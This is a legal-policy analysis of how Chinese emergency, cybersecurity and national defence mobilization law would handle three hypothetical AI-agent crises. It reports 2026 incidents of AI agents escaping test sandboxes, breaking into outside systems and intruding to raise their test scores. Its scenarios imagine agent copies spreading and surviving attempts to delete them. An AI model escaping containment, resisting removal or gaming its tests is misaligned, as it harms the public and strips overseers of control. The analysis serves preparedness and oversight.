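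Leaders may also have worried about how investors and foreign governments would react to a declaration, though no known document shows this. They certainly worried about the economic effects of lockdowns. Two days before Shanghai's began, Wu Fan, a member of the city's expert team, said publicly that the city could not stop because it mattered too much to the national and world economies. By the time Wuhan had closed its airport, a declaration would have added little to the alarm abroad. It might have mattered more in Shanghai, China's financial centre, where investors could have read the country's first declaration as a sign of political trouble.

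The most speculative explanation is that leaders wanted to avoid a comparison with 1989. They could have had good reason to, because the constitutional power that became the state of emergency was last used, under its old name, to impose martial law in Beijing that year. Such a motive would be almost impossible to document, because officials do not discuss 1989 openly. The leadership let Beijing districts announce a "wartime" state in June 2020, which is some evidence against this explanation and against the idea that leaders were anxious about alarming language in general. But military slogans are common in Party campaigns, while a constitutional declaration would have been unprecedented.

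### What this record can predict

The four cases provide only one real test of whether China's leaders would declare a state of emergency in a disaster without major disorder. SARS came before the power to declare one existed, and Xinjiang was a riot for which martial law was the more natural choice. Wuhan and Shanghai were parts of the same epidemic, under the same leader and the same policy, so they count as one test, although it lasted almost three years and affected every province.

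In a new kind of crisis, the authorities would very probably begin with ordinary emergency response under a Party-led command, and they could impose severe restrictions without changing the legal regime. Local officials might exceed their powers or use dramatic labels, and the central government might not correct them for months. Strict controls would not prove that a state of emergency was in force, since all of these cases had such controls without one.

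The record is much less useful for predicting what would happen if ordinary powers were clearly missing. In both outbreaks, China already had an infectious disease law, passed in 1989, and a national network of disease control centres and neighbourhood committees that could guard the door of almost every building. The government would have less specialised law to use against a crisis that spread through computer networks, and closing buildings would do little to stop it. It would then be harder to argue that ordinary powers were enough, but the Party would be just as able to give orders.

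Xinjiang suggests that officials might act without a clear legal basis. But the regional authorities there faced a familiar kind of unrest and already had the means to cut the connections. If leaders faced a threat they did not know how to stop, they might want the Standing Committee to write new rules, and a declaration could give those rules a constitutional basis. The past four cases don't show which course they would choose.

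## Three hypothetical AI crises worked through

In the first case, an AI agent disrupts hospitals for less than six hours, and the crisis stays within ordinary emergency response. In the second, power and payments fail in twelve provinces for 72 hours, which could justify a state of emergency. In the third, a foreign state's AI causes similar damage, which could justify national defence mobilization. The legal response depends less on the size of the damage than on whether ordinary measures are working and whether more attacks are likely.

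| Hypothetical case | Regime | Who decides | Legal test | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in three provinces, with the agent off within six hours | Emergency response | State Council, or the provincial governments jointly | State of emergency test missed, because ordinary measures worked | Copies of the agent are still running where the developer cannot reach them |
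| Power and payments in twelve provinces, for 72 hours | State of emergency | NPC Standing Committee | Probably met | Ordinary measures begin to reduce the harm |
| The same failure in parts of one province | State of emergency | State Council | Possibly met, but harder to show | The emergency has to cover the whole province |
| Similar damage by a foreign state's system | National defence mobilization, possibly alongside a state of emergency | NPC Standing Committee, though the State Council and Central Military Commission can act first | Met if the threat continues | Nobody directed the system |

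### The AI incidents of 2026

All three cases assume that an AI agent can interfere with computers it was not meant to reach, as has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

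On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to Channel NewsAsia's version of the same Reuters report. TC260, citing industry reports, writes in its latest framework that some models broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee does not claim to have investigated the incidents itself.

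These accounts describe intrusions but no failures of hospitals, electricity or payments. The hospital case goes only a little beyond them, because it needs just one faulty product with access its customers have already granted. The twelve-province case is much more speculative, because the agent would have to survive attempts to remove it, spread widely and disable several essential services at once.

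### Hospitals in three provinces

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells an AI agent that manages bed bookings and patient records. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, the agent starts locking staff out of the record systems at 60 hospitals in Zhejiang, Anhui and Jiangxi. Doctors postpone operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. At 2:30 p.m. the company cuts off the agent's access, and the lockouts stop.

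The national authorities might learn of this early or very late. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a translation of the rules in force since November 2025, gives operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident to the cybersecurity authorities and the police. For incidents in the two highest grades, those authorities then have half an hour to inform the national level. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which then has one hour to tell the CAC.

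If one of the larger hospitals counts as critical infrastructure, Beijing should know by about 10:30 a.m. If none does, and everyone uses the full time allowed, Beijing might not know until 2 p.m., half an hour before the company solves the problem. The first report can leave out the cause if the operator cannot assess it yet, but the operator must supply the missing information within 24 hours.

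Officials would most likely classify this as a cybersecurity incident, and therefore as an accident. If a cybersecurity incident causes an emergency, Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law (translated by CSET, 2025) requires them to handle the emergency under laws such as the Emergency Response Law.

They could also consider the Public Health Emergency Response Law, which covers "other" events that seriously affect public life and health. That phrase follows a list of epidemics, unexplained illnesses and mass poisonings, so a computer failure fits less well. The choice of law would affect which ministry coordinates the response, but Article 103 applies to both accidents and health incidents.

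Under Article 18 of the Emergency Response Law, an incident that crosses administrative boundaries is the responsibility of the lowest government above all the affected areas, or of the governments above each area acting jointly. Here that means the State Council or the three provincial governments together. The provinces could probably manage a disruption of a few hours jointly, perhaps with guidance from a State Council working group.

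The measures would be simple:

- The authorities order the company to stop the agent, under Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law or Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law.
- They require its engineers to help restore the hospitals' systems, and demand the agent's logs.
- They move patients who cannot wait to hospitals that are still working.

They would have no reason to close the data centre where the agent runs, because stopping one service is enough and Article 10 requires the less harmful option.

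The incident could still receive the highest grade. The CAC's December 2023 draft grading guide would normally treat a cybersecurity incident as especially major if it meets any one of several conditions, such as a complete outage of critical infrastructure for at least six hours or direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (about $15 million). The final thresholds may differ.

The six hours in the draft refer to how long service is interrupted. If the agent stopped at 2:30 p.m. but a critical hospital system stayed down until 5 p.m., the interruption would have lasted eight hours. The incident could then be especially major even though the agent ran for less than six.

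A higher grade would not make a state of emergency lawful. An ordinary order to one company stopped the harm, so the test in Article 103 is not met, however much the disruption cost. The answer could change if the agent had copied itself to servers outside the company's control and continued to lock staff out after 2:30 p.m. Even then, officials would first have to consider whether they could find and disconnect those servers with their ordinary powers.

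Article 87 requires an investigation of the losses afterwards. If the company had neglected its security duties and critical infrastructure lost its main functions, Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. A company that took proper precautions and reported promptly may receive a lower penalty or none, which gives it some reason to call the authorities before it fully understands the problem.

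### Twelve provinces without power or payments

In this case, copies of an agent are running in data centres across twelve provinces. At 6 a.m. on Monday they disrupt electricity distribution and the main payment networks. Engineers remove some copies, but others replace them. On Tuesday the State Council approves network restrictions in the worst-hit areas, but copies elsewhere keep running. By 6 a.m. on Thursday, tens of millions of people have had no reliable electricity for 72 hours.

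This would easily be an especially major incident, because one of the draft guide's conditions is that it affects the electricity, water, heating or transport of more than 10 million people. The State Council would probably set up a national command on Monday, while provinces activated Level I responses.

The ordinary measures would go well beyond the network restrictions. Officials could order data centres to disconnect affected servers, requisition clean machines for hospitals and banks, and call in specialists. Under Article 75, the State Council could take emergency economic measures, such as giving payment systems priority access to the remaining computing capacity.

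The legal basis for the network restrictions would be slightly uncertain at first. CSET translates Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law as covering national security and public order "or" a major social security incident. The Chinese text has a comma instead of "or", so the broader reading, that either is enough, is less certain than the translation suggests. By Tuesday this might hardly matter, because a long payments failure could cause enough disorder to count as a social security incident.

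That classification would also let officials use Article 74 to control supplies of fuel as well as electricity. Many of the data centres would be running on backup generators, so officials could stop fuel deliveries to an operator that refused to shut down.

Article 103 requires that all ordinary measures be inadequate, and the failure of regional network restrictions does not prove that. The State Council would also have to explain why it could not order every data centre in the twelve provinces to close.

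It might have a good answer. Closing them all could stop most of the copies, but it would also shut down hospital systems, banks and the tools that engineers need to restore the power. Article 10 would bar officials from doing this if a less harmful measure would work. In a state of emergency, NPC Standing Committee rules could provide such a measure by requiring every operator to search its servers, preserve evidence and delete the remaining copies, so that clean systems could stay online.

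The situation would therefore probably meet the test by Thursday if the harm were still severe, officials had used or properly ruled out the ordinary options, and the proposed rules offered a realistic way to remove the copies. The case for a declaration would be much weaker on Monday morning, because officials would not yet know whether disconnecting servers worked.

The NPC Standing Committee would make the decision, since the emergency would cover entire provinces. It would also need to adopt the search-and-delete rules, because the declaration alone would not create them.

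A nationwide declaration would be harder to justify unless copies were active in the other provinces or very likely to spread there. The authorities could still warn operators in those provinces and use ordinary powers against any copies they found.

The answer would change if ordinary measures began to work. Suppose 40 million people had no electricity on Monday, 22 million on Tuesday and nine million on Wednesday. The harm would still be serious, but officials would clearly be mitigating it. If the figures were instead 40 million, 38 million and 41 million, the argument for a state of emergency would be far stronger.

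Even then, China's leaders might not declare one. Meeting the test permits a declaration without forcing it, and they avoided one throughout COVID-19.

### The same failure in parts of one province

Now suppose the agent affects only three cities in Guizhou, a province in south-west China with many large data centres. Electricity and payments fail in those cities for 72 hours, while the rest of the province works normally. In this case, the State Council could declare a state of emergency in the three cities without asking the NPC Standing Committee.

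The smaller area makes the decision faster but the test harder to meet. A regional network restriction could isolate all the known copies at once, which was impossible when they were spread across twelve provinces. The government could also bring in generators, engineers and spare servers from the rest of the country. Officials would need a convincing reason why these measures were not enough, such as copies hidden in the systems that control the local power stations.

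The incident would also need the highest grade. The draft guide's population condition requires disruption to the work and lives of at least 30% of a province's people, and disruption in three cities might not reach that share. But an incident normally needs to meet only one of the guide's conditions, so a long interruption of critical infrastructure could be enough.

If the test were met, the premier would probably sign an order naming the three cities. The NPC Standing Committee would probably still have to make any new rules on searching private servers or deleting copies, so the local route might save less time than it appears.

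The decision would move back to the Standing Committee if the emergency had to cover all of Guizhou. Harm spreading to a fourth city would not by itself move it, because four cities are still only part of the province. The developer's location in Beijing would not matter either, as long as the authorities could deal with the company under ordinary law.

### Similar damage by a foreign state's system

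In the last case, the damage is the same as in the twelve-province case, but investigators conclude that a foreign intelligence service is operating the system. They also find that it has access to railways and ports that are still working, so more attacks seem likely.

Officials should still begin with ordinary emergency response. If that failed, the case for a state of emergency would be the same as before. The foreign attack is also a reason for national defence mobilization, because the continuing threat to security and development interests would meet the legal trigger.

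If an attack on the railways seemed imminent, the State Council and the Central Military Commission could take mobilization measures before the NPC Standing Committee had decided.

Mobilization would help mainly with the next attack. The government could call up network specialists, give military suppliers priority and control communications. The April 2026 draft, available on NPC Observer, would also let mobilization offices gather information directly when they could not easily get it through the normal survey system. Officials could use that power to find spare servers. The draft requires tiered protection for important economic and military targets, which could cover the ports and railways.

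The draft also requires special measures to end when they are no longer necessary. Controls on networks might therefore have to end once engineers had secured the networks, even if mobilization continued because the foreign threat remained. The adopted law appears to strengthen this limit. The *Intelligence Brief* (2026) from Datenna, a company that sells data on China, reports that the law requires special measures to meet standards of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness".

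Mobilization over a cyberattack alone would still be a drastic step. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (2026) describes the revised law as meant mainly for a major conflict, particularly over Taiwan. This is an outside agency's judgement, and the law's text is broader, but it shows how other governments might interpret a mobilization order.

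A state of war would need a separate decision, and a short payment outage would not amount to the armed attack that could justify that decision.

The answer on mobilization would change if nobody had directed the system. The July intrusion shows how easily officials could mistake an undirected intrusion for a directed one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, but they had escaped from a test. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, their origin would have pointed to the United States, but it would not have shown that the US government ordered the intrusion.

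Chinese officials may already be inclined to suspect American systems. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His warning is a reason to prepare, but it would not be evidence of who carried out a particular attack.

Better evidence would show what instructions the agents received, who paid for the servers and whether the attack continued after the developer tried to stop it. The foreign developer could provide some of this if it cooperated. Investigators could also use Chinese tools. Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

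### The least drastic regime for each measure

Most measures in the three cases require only ordinary emergency response. The table gives the least drastic regime that permits each measure, and its last column gives the main limit. The claim that these powers apply to AI is an inference from their general wording.

| Measure | Least drastic regime | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a service | Emergency response | Emergency Response Law, Article 73; Cybersecurity Law, Article 57 | The order must help to control the harm |
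| Close a data centre | Emergency response | Emergency Response Law, Article 73 | Officials should disconnect only some servers if that is enough |
| Cut a regional network | Emergency response | Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | The State Council must decide or approve, and the legal basis is clearest for a major social security incident |
| Requisition computing capacity | Emergency response | Emergency Response Law, Articles 12 and 76 | Physical servers are clearly covered, but rented cloud capacity is less certain |
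| Compel engineers to help | Emergency response | Emergency Response Law, Article 73 | The power does not clearly allow officials to confine them to their workplace |
| Impose a curfew | Martial law | Martial Law, Article 15 | There must be turmoil, a riot or a serious disturbance |
| Deploy troops | Emergency response | Emergency Response Law, Article 24 | Troops join rescue and response work on the orders of the State Council and the Central Military Commission |

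Officials can restrict movement under ordinary emergency response as well as through a formal curfew. If a power failure left a city's streets dangerous at night, they could probably tell people to stay inside under Article 73. A formal curfew under the Martial Law is stricter, because anyone on the street must carry an identity document and a special pass.

Troops can also have different jobs. Soldiers who deliver generators to hospitals are part of ordinary emergency response. The armed police can do more without martial law, since the People's Armed Police Law makes them responsible for social security incidents and terrorism as well as rescue. Soldiers enforcing a curfew or dispersing crowds across a city would be a reason to look for a martial law order. Article 31 of the Martial Law makes a narrow exception for a sudden, serious disturbance in part of a county or city.

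The table doesn't list a state of emergency as the least drastic regime for any measure, because Chinese law attaches so few specific powers to it.

### Escalating too early

In the hospital case, a declaration before the company had tried to switch off the agent would be too early. Suppose the State Council declared a state of emergency in the affected cities at 11 a.m. The company would still have stopped the agent by 2:30 p.m. with an ordinary technical step. The declaration would have contributed nothing, and it might have frightened patients away from working hospitals and led people to withdraw cash.

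A declaration for the three whole provinces would probably come too late to matter, because the NPC Standing Committee would need about a day to meet and the agent would be switched off long before then.

Some signs would suggest that a state of emergency had been declared too early. Officials might describe the threat as unprecedented without naming the ordinary measures they had considered. They might declare the emergency across a much larger area than the one harmed, or announce no new measures afterwards. None of these signs is conclusive, but they would be good reasons to ask why an order to the developer was not enough.

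In the foreign attack case, the danger is that China mobilizes before it has sound evidence. Officials might publicly blame a foreign government on the first day because the attack came from servers in its territory. Reservists might receive call-up notices while engineers were still working out what the system was. If the evidence later showed that the agents had escaped from a private company, China would have mobilized against a government that had not attacked it.

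That government might put its own forces on alert, and Chinese leaders could take this as confirmation of their first suspicion. Officials can reduce the risk by saying publicly that they have not yet identified the attacker.

### Escalating too late

Escalating too late would be harder to recognise, because the official documents would look normal. In the twelve-province case, the State Council might renew the same network restrictions on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday while the number of people without electricity stayed the same. Each order could be lawful, but the repeated renewals would suggest that officials had no other ordinary measures that were likely to work.

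Another warning sign would be local officials using powers they do not have. A city might order companies to delete every copy of a model, or send inspectors to search private servers without a clear legal basis. Some companies would comply and others would refuse, so copies could survive where inspectors could not enter. A county might also announce "wartime" controls, as some local governments did during COVID-19.

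The delay could begin with the developer, which might spend most of a day trying to fix the agent quietly because it feared a fine. Under the reporting rules, late, incomplete or false reports that cause serious harm lead to heavier penalties for the company and the people responsible. Officials who learned of the agent on Monday evening instead of Monday morning would have missed the best chance to disconnect it before it spread.

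Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law allows disciplinary action when local governments or government departments respond too late and cause harm. It also covers unlawful measures that violate people's rights to life and health. But the law has no specific penalty for the State Council or the NPC Standing Committee if they wait too long to declare a state of emergency. Local officials therefore have a personal reason to act quickly, while the two national bodies face mainly political pressure.

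Waiting is reasonable while ordinary measures are reducing the harm, but it becomes much more damaging once officials can identify a necessary measure that they have no legal power to take. In the twelve-province case, this might happen on Wednesday, when engineers know how to find the remaining copies but some operators refuse to let them search.

If the State Council asked for a Standing Committee session that day, the search rules could be in force on Thursday. Waiting until the following Monday might leave hospitals on backup power for five more days.
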